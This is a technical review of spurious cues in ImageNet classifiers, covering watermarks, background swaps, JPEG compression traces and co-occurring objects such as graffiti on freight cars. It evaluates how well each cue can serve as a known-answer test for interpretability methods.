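Anders and colleagues first found suspicious marks in the training images by clustering heatmaps, then tested whether VGG-16 depended on them. They cut a mark out of a training photograph and pasted it onto the validation images of 100 classes. They then compared two versions of the network. One had some further ordinary training, and the other had the same training but with the mark pasted onto images from all the classes, so that the mark no longer helped to tell the classes apart. If the mark lowers the first version's performance much more than the second's, the first was probably relying on it.

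The central watermark on cartons passed this test clearly. The mark in the lower right corner, which comes from the trading site Alibaba, had only a weak effect on either version. Anders and colleagues point out that it appears in many classes, so it is weak evidence for any one of them, and that it is small and near the edge, where the random cropping used in training would often remove it.

The class "garbage truck" surprised the researchers. A group of its training photographs share a watermark in the lower left corner, and the heatmaps highlighted it, but pasting it onto other images barely changed either version's accuracy. The experiment could easily have missed a real effect, so this result doesn't show that the heatmaps gave a false alarm. Accuracy was averaged over 100 classes with 50 validation images each, so garbage trucks made up only 1 percent of the images. In ViT-L/16, the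 carton watermark helps the model recognize real cartons but rarely makes it label other objects as cartons. If the garbage truck watermark works the same way, average accuracy would hardly change. No one can say whether the watermark is a shortcut until someone measures the "garbage truck" score on images of garbage trucks with and without it.

For "mountain bike", the heatmaps picked out a group of photographs with a grey border and a watermark. The team computed a concept activation vector for the border and added it to the activations of every image. This lowered the accuracy of the ordinary network far more than that of a version trained to ignore the direction, so the direction affects the ordinary network's predictions. The experiment does not show how adding a grey border to a photograph of a bicycle would affect the prediction, which would be easy to test.

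| Class | Mark | Evidence of reliance |
|---|---|---|
| carton | Chinese characters, centre | Strong: adding them to images changes predictions in many networks |
| monitor, broom, apron, safe | Chinese characters, any position | Moderate: adding them shifts the class score, with no measured effect on labels |
| mountain bike | Grey border and watermark | Indirect: a pattern in heatmaps, plus an intervention on activations |
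| garbage truck | Watermark, lower left | Unclear: a pattern in heatmaps, but pasting it in had little effect on accuracy |
| carton and many others | Alibaba mark, lower right | Weak: pasting it in had little effect on accuracy |
| stole | Rounded corners on the picture | Weak: pasting them in had no clear effect, and few training images have them |

Only the first row meets the standard for a known shortcut. The second comes close, and a researcher who wants a less famous test case than "carton" could start with it.

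### Newer networks

The networks in these experiments date from 2023 or earlier. More recent work confirms that writing still misleads image models, though it mostly concerns a different effect. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) includes ImageNet photographs in which the most influential patches lie on a watermark. *From What to How* (2025) reports a search through the internal components of several CLIP networks that found more than 220 failures of four recurring kinds, one of which is text embedded in the image. The CLIP networks resisted visual distractors better than ordinary linear classifiers did, but did significantly worse when the distractor was text.

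The name "ImageNet-W" now refers to two things. In *SwordBench* (2026), it means photographs from ten classes, such as "husky", "pizza" and "church", with the English name of a class written over them. The benchmark uses CLIP, DINOv2 and SigLIP, and keeps only the word-class pairs for which the word causes a significant drop in accuracy. A network that labels a husky "church" because that word is written on the photograph is using the word's meaning. In the other ImageNet-W, the ResNet-50 labels a hen "carton" because of characters that mean "shortcut", so it cannot be using their meaning. An interpretability method might detect one of these mechanisms and miss the other, and results on one ImageNet-W don't carry over to the other.

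Remeasuring the Carton Gap on a current model requires a few hundred photographs of plain cartons, because fifty are too few to measure a small gap precisely. When Li and colleagues retrained the last layer of their ResNet-50 on ordinary ImageNet images, the gap fell from +40 to +30 even though they were not trying to remove the shortcut.

### The watermark as a test case

The watermark is a good test because researchers know which class it favours and roughly how strongly. They can also add it to any photograph at a chosen position, which gives pairs of images that differ only in the watermark. The other scripts serve as controls. A method that attributes "carton" as much to English letters as to Chinese characters is demonstrably wrong about the ResNet-50.

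Li and colleagues also produced a pair of networks useful for catching false alarms. They froze the ResNet-50 and trained two new last layers, one on ordinary images and one on images that included random Chinese, Japanese and Korean characters. Overall accuracy is almost the same (76.4 and 76.3 percent), but the first has a Carton Gap of +30 and an IN-W Gap of −25.4, while the second has +14 and −5.8. Everything below the last layer is identical, so a probe for the watermark would give the same result on both networks, although the second relies on the watermark much less. A method meant to measure how much a network uses the watermark should give different results for the two.

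Training against a different shortcut can increase a network's reliance on the watermark. When Li and colleagues retrained the last layer on images with swapped backgrounds, the Carton Gap rose from +30 to +36, and retraining on images with altered textures had the same effect. The difference is only three photographs, but both edits leave the watermark legible. Alavi notes that there is still no theory of when suppressing one shortcut strengthens another. A network described as "debiased" may therefore still be a good one on which to test whether an interpretability method finds the watermark.

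The test's main weakness is that it is easy. The watermark is large and sharp-edged, and anyone who looks at a page of photographs that strongly activate a component that responds to it will notice Chinese characters across all of them. A method that finds it might still miss a diffuse cue such as grass or fog. The watermark is also well known, which makes a blind test difficult, since even a language model asked to name the pattern may have been trained on text about it. A partial remedy is to give the person or program several candidates, such as Chinese characters, English letters, Arabic letters and a plain translucent band, and ask them to rank these by effect on the "carton" score, without identifying the network.

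The watermark is a harder test than it looks because it lies across the middle of the photograph, where the carton also is. Li and colleagues found that heatmaps for the ResNet-50 highlight the watermark region, but they add that this overlap makes the maps hard to interpret, and suggest that it may be why earlier researchers overlooked the shortcut. A bright patch in the centre could mean that the network is using either the watermark or the carton. Moving the watermark to a corner separates the two. The random positions in *Mark My Words* suggest that some effect will survive the move, but the researcher would have to measure how much.

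### Writing that belongs to the object

A watermark on a photograph of a carton is a clear case of a spurious feature because the writing is on the photograph and not on the carton. The lettering on a police van is on the van itself, and it is a large part of what makes the van a police van. If someone paints over the lettering in the image and the network's score for "police van" falls, the lower score is correct, because the edit has also changed the correct label to that of an ordinary van.

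Cartons are a difficult case because a photograph of one can contain both a watermark and characters printed on the cardboard. A network that learned to respond to the printed characters would also respond to a watermark with similar strokes. The experiments with ImageNet-W cannot distinguish a network that learned "watermark" from one that learned "Chinese characters" anywhere in the image. A researcher could test this by making four versions of each photograph of a plain carton: one unchanged, one with characters drawn onto the cardboard in perspective, one with the same characters laid over the picture, and one with both. If the characters raise the score equally on the cardboard and over the picture, a method that reports "Chinese characters" is correct, and one that reports "watermark" is too specific.

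The other three kinds of writing in *Mark My Words*, Latin letters, Hindi characters and digits, pose the same problem. They mostly raised the scores of classes such as "web site" and "book jacket", and the team declined to call this a shortcut because text belongs on those objects. That seems right, and adding letters cannot test for a shortcut in "book jacket", because a photograph with a line of letters across it does look more like the front of a book.

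## Backgrounds and other cues spread across the image

The scenery behind an animal is harder to work with than a watermark, which researchers can paste anywhere on any photograph, because scenery fills most of the picture and differs from one photograph to the next. Researchers measure a classifier's reliance on scenery by putting the same object in front of a different background. This gives a good estimate of how much the background matters overall, but little information about what in the background matters.

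### ImageNet-9 and the BG-Gap

The best-known test of this kind comes from Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*. They grouped 370 ImageNet classes into nine broad ones (dog, bird, vehicle, reptile, carnivore, insect, instrument, primate and fish) and called the result ImageNet-9. Its test set has 450 photographs per class. A program called GrabCut traced the outline of each object, and the team threw out the worst outlines by hand. They then made several versions of each photograph, including these:

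| Version | Object | Background |
|---|---|---|
| Original | unchanged | unchanged |
| Only-BG-T | covered with repeated strips of the background | unchanged |
| Only-FG | unchanged | black |
| Mixed-Same | unchanged | from a photograph of the same class |
| Mixed-Rand | unchanged | from a photograph of a random class |

Only-BG-T uses strips, though they look crude, because the alternative is *inpainting*, in which a neural network fills the hole left by the object with something plausible. Such a network may have learned that insects often appear on flowers, and could therefore fill a hole on a flower with an insect.

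Networks that the team trained only on backgrounds classified 40 to 50 percent of test images correctly, where guessing gives 11 percent. A little of this comes from the size of the covered rectangle, which hints at the size of the object. So backgrounds do correlate with the classes. To find out whether ordinary networks rely on them, Xiao and colleagues defined

BG-Gap = accuracy on Mixed-Same − accuracy on Mixed-Rand.

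In both versions, the object has rough edges and perhaps a thin rim of its old background, so these flaws should lower accuracy about equally.

| Network (accuracies in percent) | Training images | Original | Only-BG-T | Mixed-Same | Mixed-Rand | BG-Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV3 | ImageNet-1k | 91.0 | 15.7 | 69.7 | 56.1 | 13.6 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | ImageNet-1k | 95.6 | 11.9 | 79.7 | 67.8 | 11.9 |
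| ResNet-50 | ImageNet-1k | 96.2 | 17.8 | 82.3 | 76.3 | 6.0 |
| ResNet-50 | the nine classes only | 96.3 | 43.6 | 89.9 | 75.6 | 14.3 |

The ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet-1k loses 19.9 points of accuracy between Original and Mixed-Rand, but it also loses 13.9 points in Mixed-Same, the control, where the background comes from the right class. The difference of 6.0 points is the estimate of how much the model relies on backgrounds, and without the control it would be about three times as large. The estimate is probably too low, because the class "bird" covers 52 ImageNet classes. An ostrich in Mixed-Same may therefore be placed on the open sea, and any accuracy lost as a result counts towards the 13.9 points.

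The gap more than doubles when the same architecture is trained on only the nine classes. Xiao and colleagues tested two explanations, but training on finer classes narrowed the gap by only 2.3 points and adding images hardly narrowed it, so the cause remains unknown.

The study also reports that networks trained on ImageNet-9 "require" the background for about 35 percent of images, meaning that they classify the original correctly and the Mixed-Rand version wrongly. This count has no Mixed-Same control, so it includes images that the networks got wrong because of the cutting and pasting itself. For 87.5 percent of objects, the study found at least one background that made the network name the background's class instead of the object's. This is a worst-case measure, because the test set offers each object up to 3,600 backgrounds from other classes. If each background had an independent 1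 in 1,700 chance of fooling the network, 88 percent of objects would still meet one that did. The success rates of single backgrounds are more informative. One insect background made the network answer "insect" for 52 percent of the objects that were not insects.

### Newer networks

Xiao and colleagues found that more accurate networks were better at classifying from the background alone, but less misled by a wrong background. Later studies tested many more networks, mostly with new versions of the test, so their results are not directly comparable to the BG-Gaps above.

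In *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) tested 35 networks, including vision transformers and CLIP, on all 1,000 classes. Given only an inpainted background, six representative networks predicted the missing object's exact class 13.3 percent of the time on average, compared with 0.1 percent by chance. That is surprisingly high given that the ResNet-50 reached 17.8 percent on Only-BG-T with just nine classes. Tiling destroys the layout of a scene and inpainting mostly keeps it, so how the hole is filled may matter as much as the choice of network. About a quarter of the wrong answers fell among the 25 classes most similar to the right one, roughly nine times the chance rate. A background therefore seems to indicate a group of related classes, so water may help a network distinguish fish from birds but not a tench from a goldfish.

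Bersch and colleagues also varied how badly object and background mismatch. Each class i has a row of weights uᵢ in a classifier's last layer, and they defined the distance between two classes as

D(i, j) = 1 − cosine similarity of uᵢ and uⱼ,

averaged over ten networks after rescaling. As the distance between the object's class and the background's class grew, accuracy fell steadily in all 35 networks, by 9 to 19 points from the closest pairs to the farthest. The decline depends on this choice of distance, because distances taken from a dictionary-like hierarchy of nouns or from text gave different curves. It also isn't universal across scenes. Accuracy rose with distance for a minority of backgrounds, more often human surroundings than natural ones.

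### Noise on the object, noise on the background

Moayeri and colleagues avoided cutting and pasting by adding noise to the object or the background in images from RIVAL10, a dataset of about 26,000 photographs in ten classes. They froze each network and trained a new last layer for those classes, so the results describe the network's features combined with a new classifier. They summarised each network by its relative foreground sensitivity, which is higher when noise on the object harms performance more than noise on the background.

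The lowest values came from ResNets given *adversarial training*, in which training images carry tiny alterations chosen to fool the network. This was unexpected because earlier work had linked reliance on backgrounds to being easy to fool. The strength of the alterations made little difference. SimCLR, a ResNet-50 that learned without labels by matching altered copies of the same photograph, had the next lowest value. CLIP training also lowered the measure in both ResNets and transformers.

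Neuhaus and colleagues found the bird feeder and graffiti cues in an adversarially trained ResNet-50. Such a network may rely on cues like these more than an ordinary ResNet-50 does, which matters when choosing test cases.

Among vision transformers, those with 32-pixel patches had lower foreground sensitivity than those with 16-pixel patches. When the team replaced backgrounds with plain grey, the transformers did well, while the adversarially trained ResNets and SimCLR lost the most accuracy. Results also depended heavily on the object's class. For ships, noise on the background often did more harm than noise on the ship.

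Grad-CAM heatmaps did not reflect these differences between networks. The team kept the pixels with a heatmap value of at least 0.5 and measured how much they overlapped with the object's outline. Four other ways of scoring the match also failed to separate the networks consistently. One likely reason is that a heatmap scaled from 0 to 1 ranks the regions within an image but doesn't measure how far the network's score would fall without them.

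Heatmaps were more useful for suggesting cues. When the team sorted photographs by how little the heatmap highlighted the object relative to the rest of the image, they found water and coasts behind ships, and twigs and branches around birds. The noise test cannot confirm that the water is the cue, because nobody changed the water alone.

### Small objects

ImageNet objects are usually large and near the centre. Fatima, Jung and Keuper (2025), in *Corner Cases*, asked what happens when they are not. They cut out each object with its bounding box, shrank it, and placed it in the centre or the top right corner of an inpainted background. The background came either from the object's own photograph or from another one. They called the dataset Hard-Spurious-ImageNet. These are the accuracies for a ResNet-50 that scores 80.2 percent on ordinary validation images:

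| Object's share of the image | Centre, own background | Centre, random background | Corner, own background | Corner, random background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/16 | 45.8 | 11.8 | 36.7 | 6.8 |
| 9/64 | 62.2 | 23.4 | 56.8 | 24.2 |
| 1/4 | 72.4 | 55.9 | 70.2 | 55.6 |

A random background lowers accuracy on a centred object by 17 points when the object fills a quarter of the image and by 34 points when it fills a sixteenth. In ConvNeXt-Base, a more recent convolutional network, the drop grows from 12 to 39 points.

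Fatima and colleagues conclude that both object size and position affect reliance on the background, with size mattering far more. The evidence on position is mixed. For the smallest objects, the random background lowers this ResNet-50's accuracy by 34 points in the centre and 30 in the corner, which suggests that the network depends slightly less on the background when the object is in the corner. The proportional loss suggests the opposite, because the network keeps 26 percent of its accuracy in the centre and only 18 percent in the corner.

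Pasting probably makes all these drops in accuracy larger. The cut-out is a rectangle that includes a little of the original background, and its edges will usually stand out more against a random background than against its own. A second version of the dataset puts ten classes, nine of them dogs, on backgrounds from classes that a network could often identify from the background alone, such as "snorkel" and "bobsled". On these images, the ResNet-50 classified none of the smallest corner objects correctly.

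### Traces of the camera

A background occupies a definite part of the image, but faint traces of how a photograph was taken and stored, such as the camera model or the strength of the JPEG compression, run through the whole picture. These traces can act as a shortcut if photographs of some classes tend to come from certain cameras or websites.

In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) measured the association between class and JPEG settings with Cramér's V, which runs from 0 (no association) to 1. V was 0.047 in ImageNet-1k and 0.067 in the larger ImageNet-21k. They then tested networks trained on these images in two ways.

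The first, a probe in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet-1k, correctly identified which of six JPEG compression levels had been used on an image 37.3 percent of the time, compared with 17 percent for guessing. It identified the camera maker, out of nine, 23.8 percent of the time.

The second test measured whether compression interferes with recognition. The team classified each test image by the labels of the training images with the most similar activations. In one run, only training images of the correct class shared the test image's compression, and in the other, only images of the wrong classes did. If compression had no effect on the activations, accuracy would be the same in both runs. It differed by 2.7 points, and by 4.2 points when the team varied resizing instead.

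To test whether the association causes the sensitivity, they artificially strengthened it. They assigned one of 22 JPEG settings to each ImageNet class, applied it to a chosen share of the class's images, and gave the rest random settings. Larger shares improved the probe's performance and increased the interference from compression. The interference was also greatest for the strongest association with three sets of 6.4 million captioned web images, in which the association between topic and camera settings was 0.166, 0.255 and 0.396.

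The results with planted cues are convincing, but the evidence for a natural JPEG shortcut is weaker. Planting the cue in 10 percent of images gives a Cramér's V of about 0.1, so the natural association in ImageNet-1k is about as strong as planting it in 5 percent. Stojnić and colleagues point out that a network trained on images compressed with random settings encodes JPEG compression less than one trained on the original images. But training on randomly compressed images could itself teach a network to ignore compression, even if the original images had no association to remove.

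Their comparison of layers illustrates the difference between encoding a cue and relying on it. In the ordinary ResNet-50, the accuracy of the probe for JPEG compression rises until the third of five blocks and then falls, while in a network with a strong planted association it keeps rising to the end. A probe on the middle layers would detect JPEG compression in both networks, though only the second depends on it heavily.

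An invisible cue is useful in a blind test because nobody can guess it by looking at example images. It also exposes a limit of heatmaps, which can show only where a cue is. But the ordinary network would be a poor choice for such a test. Its natural sensitivity is only a few points, even in a setup designed to bring it out, and the experiment measured similarity between activations instead of the network's class scores. A network with a planted association would be better, once someone had recompressed its test images and recorded how its class scores changed.

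### Testing a method on backgrounds

Background swaps can test whether a method correctly measures how much a model relies on the background overall. Wang and Lu build matched pairs from ImageNet-9. Each pair combines the Mixed-Same and Mixed-Rand versions of an image, which show the same object in the same place, and Only-FG is used to identify the background pixels. A method that scores regions should give the background more weight in pairs where the swap changes the class score a lot.

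An interpretability method should also give different results for networks that rely on the background to different degrees. Xiao and colleagues trained one network on Mixed-Rand, where the background carries no information about the class. It scored 15 percent on backgrounds alone, and on Mixed-Rand it was 17.3 points more accurate than the same kind of network trained on the original images. Fatima and colleagues fine-tuned their ResNet-50 on equal numbers of images from every combination of size, position and background. For the smallest central objects, this reduced the accuracy drop caused by a random background from 34 points to 8.

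The second pair guards against crediting a method for a result that comes only from the size of the background. As an object shrinks from a quarter of the image to a sixteenth, the background grows from 75 to 94 percent of the pixels. A method that spread importance evenly over the image, regardless of the network, would therefore appear to detect the growing reliance on the background. But it would fail the comparison because it would give the same result for the fine-tuned network.

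Researchers have begun to use ImageNet-9 this way. *DECAF* (Lei You, 2026) reveals two images with different backgrounds step by step and tracks the difference between their scores. If the final difference is negligible, the method counts every difference along the way as "fragility". Otherwise, it counts differences in the same direction as the final one as "evidence" and the rest as "contradiction". Across 72 networks, the largest of the three matched an independently measured behaviour in 96.4 percent of cases, compared with 35.0 percent for the size of the response alone. The comparison used cases with nearly equal response sizes, so size alone could hardly do better than guessing among three options. The method also starts from a pair in which someone has already swapped the background, so the result does not show that it could identify the background as the cue.

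The greater difficulty is that "background" is a coarse answer. If one method reports water behind a ship, another reports blue, and a third reports a horizon, the BG-Gap cannot tell us which is right. Karl Li (2026), in *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images*, took a step towards a finer answer by pasting eight kinds of object onto eight named backgrounds. These are some of the changes in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with the same objects on plain grey, averaged over 20 ImageNet classifiers:

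| Object | Sky | Clouds | Grass | Sea | Building |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| airplane | −5.5 | −4.2 | −44.1 | −36.5 | −51.3 |
| truck | −0.5 | −1.3 | −18.9 | −21.4 | −6.5 |
| dog | −0.4 | +0.2 | +0.3 | +0.4 | −2.1 |

Some of these effects also appear in other classifiers. Li took the pairing of objects and backgrounds that was hardest for these 20 classifiers and tested it on different classifiers with new photographs. Their accuracy was 43.7 percent, compared with 50.3 percent for random pairings. Most of the difference came from airplanes on buildings and trucks on the sea.

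Even here, it is unclear which cue the network uses. It recognizes airplanes no better on sky than on plain grey, which suggests that grass and buildings make it less likely to answer "airplane" and that sky doesn't help. But plain grey looks like an overcast sky, so perhaps the grey images already had the helpful cue. Buildings are also cluttered, which could make an airplane harder to pick out even if the network has learned to associate airplanes with airports. Someone could separate these explanations by recolouring the sky, scrambling its texture or removing the horizon, one at a time. Only then would "sky" be a known answer for testing interpretability methods. The row for dogs could supply cases where the network doesn't rely on the background, but Li recorded only which of the eight labels scored highest, so the scores for "dog" may have moved without changing the answer.

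Cut-out objects also look unnatural. Li checked for this by pasting each object back onto its own surroundings and excluding any classifier whose number of correct answers changed by more than 8 in 800. On the new photographs, 6 of the 20 classifiers failed this check. An interpretability method applied to a composite might correctly identify the pasted edge as the cue a classifier used, but a researcher expecting "background" would mark it wrong.

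Vision transformers pose a further problem for reading maps by position. *Rethinking Global Average Pooling* (2026) reports that, on unmodified images, two transformer-based networks predicted the labelled class in background regions at rates of 89.2 and 90.3 percent, while convolutional networks did so at much lower rates. Since attention can move information between any two patches, a background patch in a late layer may hold evidence about the object. A method that highlights that patch has not necessarily shown that the network relies on the scenery.

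A map centred on the object can also mislead. *Beyond Accuracy* (Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues, 2025) scored 326 networks on a background-swap test similar to the one in ImageNet-9. Networks trained without labels and then given only a new last layer relied on the object less than ordinary supervised networks did, even though earlier research had found that transformers trained without labels produce attention maps closely aligned with objects.

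### Context as evidence

One can object that using the background is often sensible. Suppose a blurred speck in a photograph of open water looks equally like a boat or a car. If boats are 99 times as common as cars in such photographs, "boat" is right 99 percent of the time. Xiao and colleagues note that people use context, and that the background may be necessary when the object is blurred or distorted. On this view, the large effects for small objects in Hard-Spurious-ImageNet may reflect reasonable inference from poor evidence.

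Using context, such as eucalyptus leaves to recognize a koala, may not be a fault in a classifier, but a known-answer test requires only that the classifier relies on the cue. Sensible uses of context may even make better test cases, because they help networks classify images correctly and their effects can be large.

The objection matters more when deciding how to act on a method's correct findings. Moayeri and colleagues cite earlier work showing that removing spurious features can lower accuracy and harm some groups more than others. If a boat classifier relies on water, a method that reveals this has succeeded, whether or not anyone should retrain the classifier.

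## Objects that appear together

Some of ImageNet's photographs of freight cars show graffiti. A network that learns to associate graffiti with the label "freight car" loses no accuracy on ImageNet's test photographs, but it may give the same label to a wall covered in graffiti. Finding such pairs by eye would mean looking through about 1,300 training photographs for each of 1,000 classes and guessing which things in them a network uses. Researchers have instead used a trained network to make the first selection and asked people to judge only the results.

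### Five units per class

Singla and Feizi built the first large catalogue, Salient ImageNet, from a ResNet-50 with adversarial training, because the units of such networks tend to respond to things that people can recognise. Each of the 2,048 numbers before the last layer is the output of one unit. For each class they ranked the units by

importance of unit j for class i = wᵢ,ⱼ × (average of rⱼ over the training images that the network labels i),

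which is the number of points the unit adds to the class score on average. They kept the top five. For each one, crowd workers saw the five images that activated it most, with heatmaps, and copies of the images altered to activate it more strongly. The copies help when a heatmap covers two things at once. In one case it covered both a cougar and some wires, and the altered copy showed that the unit responded to the wires.

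The study covered 232 classes, which Singla and Feizi picked from those with the highest and lowest accuracy. Of the 1,160 pairs of class and unit, the workers judged 160 spurious, in 93 classes. Spurious units were more common in fourth and fifth place than higher up, so a longer list for each class would probably have turned up more. *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (Singla, Moayeri and Feizi, 2022) extended the study to the other 768 classes. The full catalogue has 5,000 pairs, and the 630 spurious ones are spread over 357 classes.

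Simple arithmetic confirms that each listed unit adds to the class score in the network that supplied the units. It is less certain what each unit responds to, because the workers inferred this from five images. When Singla and colleagues checked a larger sample of images per pair, the heatmaps still highlighted the same thing for 96.5 percent of the core pairs but only 86.8 percent of the spurious ones. Some votes were also close, such as the three-to-two vote that labeled the mountain behind the Alpine ibex as spurious.

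Like the sensitivity scores in *Mark My Words*, the importance formula leaves out competing classes. One unit that responds to mountains is spurious for "Alpine ibex", "ski" and "marmot", and core for "valley" and "volcano". Whether a mountain makes the network more likely to predict "Alpine ibex" depends on the differences between the unit's weights for these classes.

### Photographs with and without the cue

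Wang, Moayeri and colleagues (2022), in *Spuriosity Rankings*, used the same 630 pairs to sort ordinary photographs. For each photograph, they measured how many standard deviations the activation of each of its class's spurious units lay above the class average. The mean over those units is the photograph's *spuriosity*. In the "otter" class, high-spuriosity photographs show water and low-spuriosity ones show otters on land.

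Their *spurious gap* is the accuracy on the ten validation photographs with the highest spuriosity in a class minus the accuracy on the ten with the lowest. In all 89 networks they tested, accuracy averaged over the 357 classes was 10 to 30 percentage points lower without the cue.

Like the photographs of feeders without hummingbirds, these pictures are unedited, but other parts of the scene can vary along with the cue. An otter on land may also be further away or in an unusual pose, and the gap would include those effects. In a second experiment, Wang and colleagues retrained the last layers of five networks on the 100 training photographs per class with the lowest spuriosity. The gap fell below 5 points, and overall accuracy fell by 1 to 3 points. Retraining on randomly chosen photographs did not close the gap. These results would be expected if the original last layers gave the cue too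 much weight, although the retraining would also have helped with anything else that otters on land have in common.

They also found that the per-class gaps of different networks had an average correlation of 0.69, and concluded that the training data matter much more than the training method. That may be right, but the correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because every network was scored on the same 20 photographs per class. If three of the ten otters on land are mislabelled or barely visible, every network will show a gap for "otter", regardless of what it has learned about water.

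In about 16 percent of the classes, the average gap is negative. For "car wheel", where the listed cue is the metal body of a car, accuracy was 54.2 points lower on the photographs that showed the most of the car body. Car bodies are a core feature of several other classes, such as types of car, so they raise the scores for those classes more than the score for "car wheel". Of all the spurious features, 63.8 percent are core for some other class.

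Anyone using the catalogue for known-answer tests should define the expected answer by what affects the class score, not by what improves accuracy. If car bodies raise the score for "car wheel", a method that reports car bodies is correct, even though car bodies make the network worse at recognising car wheels.

### Fifteen classes with nothing else on the list

The workers judged all five units spurious for 15 classes, including "dog sled", "ski", "snorkel", "balance beam", "sunglasses", "space bar" and "puck". In *Hard ImageNet*, Moayeri, Singla and Feizi had crowd workers outline the objects in 19,847 photographs of these classes. With these outlines, the researchers could remove an object and check whether the network still predicted its class.

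The object was removed in three ways: by painting it grey, by painting a grey box over it, and by covering the box with a neighbouring piece of the photograph. A DeiT classifying over all 1,000 classes still predicted the original label more than half the time under each method. This rate was several times lower for the more typical objects in RIVAL10.

The team also gave two networks new last layers that choose among the 15 classes only:

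| Accuracy (percent) | DeiT-Small | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered photographs | 96.8 | 94.3 |
| Object painted grey | 84.2 | 75.9 |
| Grey box over the object | 80.5 | 69.4 |
| Box covered with a neighbouring piece | 81.2 | 67.4 |

Random guessing would give 6.7 percent. These figures look more alarming than the first result, but they are less informative because a keyboard with no space bar is still easy to tell from 14 other scenes.

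Networks rely on the accompanying objects partly because the labelled objects are small and often off-centre. The standard test procedure crops each photograph to a central square, which sometimes removes the labelled object. A network that names the missing object is still marked correct.

The experiment shows that, for many photographs in these classes, the object's surroundings are enough to produce the label. It doesn't show which part of the surroundings is responsible. When the skis are removed, the snow and the skier both remain, so the experiment can't determine whether a method that reports only one of them is right.

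### How the graffiti turned up

Salient ImageNet lists no spurious feature for "freight car", but ranking units by their average contribution can easily miss a cue that only a minority of the photographs contain. In an invented example, a graffiti unit adds 4 points to the "freight car" score in 15 percent of the photographs and nothing in the others, so its average contribution is 0.6 points. Five units that each add 1 point in every photograph, for features such as wheels and doors, would fill a top-five list, even though the graffiti unit adds four times as much as any of them when graffiti is present.

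Neuhaus and colleagues instead search for directions of high variation. Let ψⱼ(x) = wₖ,ⱼ rⱼ(x) be the activation of unit j in photograph x times its weight for class k, and let ψ̄ be the class average of these products. Principal component analysis finds the direction v₁ along which the products vary most, then the direction v₂ at right angles to v₁ along which they vary most, and so on. In the invented example, the wheel unit doesn't vary at all and the graffiti unit varies a lot, so graffiti ranks near the top.

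Each direction has an exact share in the score:

αₗ(x) = (sum of the entries of vₗ) × ((ψ(x) − ψ̄) · vₗ)

score for class k = α₁(x) + α₂(x) + … + α₂₀₄₈(x) + a constant.

If component 3 stands for graffiti, α₃(x) is how many more points the graffiti component adds to the "freight car" score for photograph x than for the average training photograph of a freight car.

The team then chose which components to show to people. For each of the 128 that vary most, they started from a plain grey image and changed it, within a fixed limit, to make αₗ as large as possible. They kept the ten components whose images the network assigned to the class with the most confidence. If a component's image shows graffiti but no freight car, and the network still confidently classifies it as "freight car", there is strong reason to suspect that the component is spurious. This step needs an adversarially trained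 network, because the same procedure on an ordinary one produces only meaningless noise.

A researcher looked at each component's generated image, its five most activating training photographs and their heatmaps. The researcher labelled a component spurious only if the generated image mainly showed something other than the class object, all five photographs also showed that thing, and the heatmaps lay mostly off the object. This took about 45 seconds per class. After a second labeller checked the results, 322 components in 233 classes remained.

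Finally, the team looked for real photographs of the cue alone. They sorted the 9 million OpenImages pictures by the value of the graffiti component and went through the top 625 that their network labelled "freight car". Of these, 179 contained no freight car but were also labelled "freight car" by three ordinary networks. This was the highest count for any class they tried this way. The lowest was 77, for "hummingbird".

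The same cue also affects the network that Singla and Feizi used, but their ranking missed it. Salient ImageNet lists no spurious feature for 46 of the 100 classes in the Spurious ImageNet test set. This comparison favours Spurious ImageNet, because the 100 classes were chosen from its own list, and Salient ImageNet is the longer catalogue overall. Even so, a cue's absence from a catalogue is no evidence that networks ignore it.

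### Scoring networks on the cue alone

Spurious ImageNet has 75 photographs for each of its 100 cues, and two labellers had to agree that each photograph shows the cue without the object. The AUC for "freight car" is the chance that a model gives that label a higher probability for a photograph of a real freight car than for one of graffiti alone. The table gives averages over the 100 classes, and its last column shows the effect of a correction called SpuFix.

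| Network | Training images | Accuracy on ImageNet (percent) | Mean AUC | Mean AUC with SpuFix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, adversarial training | ImageNet-1k | 57.4 | 0.630 | 0.763 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet-1k | 81.2 | 0.851 | 0.860 |
| ResNet-101 | ImageNet-1k | 82.8 | 0.748 | 0.795 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet-1k | 84.8 | 0.803 | 0.819 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet-21k, then 1k | 87.0 | 0.910 | 0.913 |
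| ViT-B | ImageNet-1k | 81.1 | 0.850 | 0.859 |
| ViT-B | ImageNet-21k, then 1k | 86.0 | 0.917 | 0.925 |
| CLIP, ViT-L/14 | LAION, 2 billion, then 1k | 88.2 | 0.912 | 0.914 |

Pretraining on ImageNet-21k helps the most consistently. Neuhaus and colleagues suggest this is because flags, bird feeders and eucalyptus have their own classes in that dataset, so the network learns to tell them from flagpoles, hummingbirds and koalas. The design of the network seems to matter less. The ordinary ResNet-50 and the ViT-B trained on the same images have almost the same AUC, and the larger ResNet-101 does worse than either.

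Some classes do much worse than the average. For "flagpole", where the cue is the American flag, the network with adversarial training has an AUC of 0.279, so in 72 percent of comparisons it gives a higher probability of "flagpole" to an image of a flag without a pole than to a validation photograph of a flagpole. This is partly because the network would get some of the validation photographs wrong anyway.

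A high AUC can also mislead, because it depends only on the order of the predicted probabilities. The pretrained ConvNeXt-L has an AUC of 0.93 on "quill", where the cue is handwriting, yet it labels more than 70 percent of the photographs of handwriting that contain no quill as "quill". Its AUC is still high because it gives even higher probabilities to photographs with a quill. For a known-answer test on a single photograph, the predicted probability is more useful than the AUC.

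### SpuFix

Because the components add up to the class score, one can subtract the graffiti component whenever it is positive:

corrected score = score − max(α_graffiti(x), 0).

For example, the network might give a photograph of a painted wall 14 points for "freight car" and 11 for "stone wall". If the graffiti component contributes 6 of the 14 points, subtracting it lowers the "freight car" score to 8, and the label becomes "stone wall". This correction doesn't require retraining the network or labeling more images.

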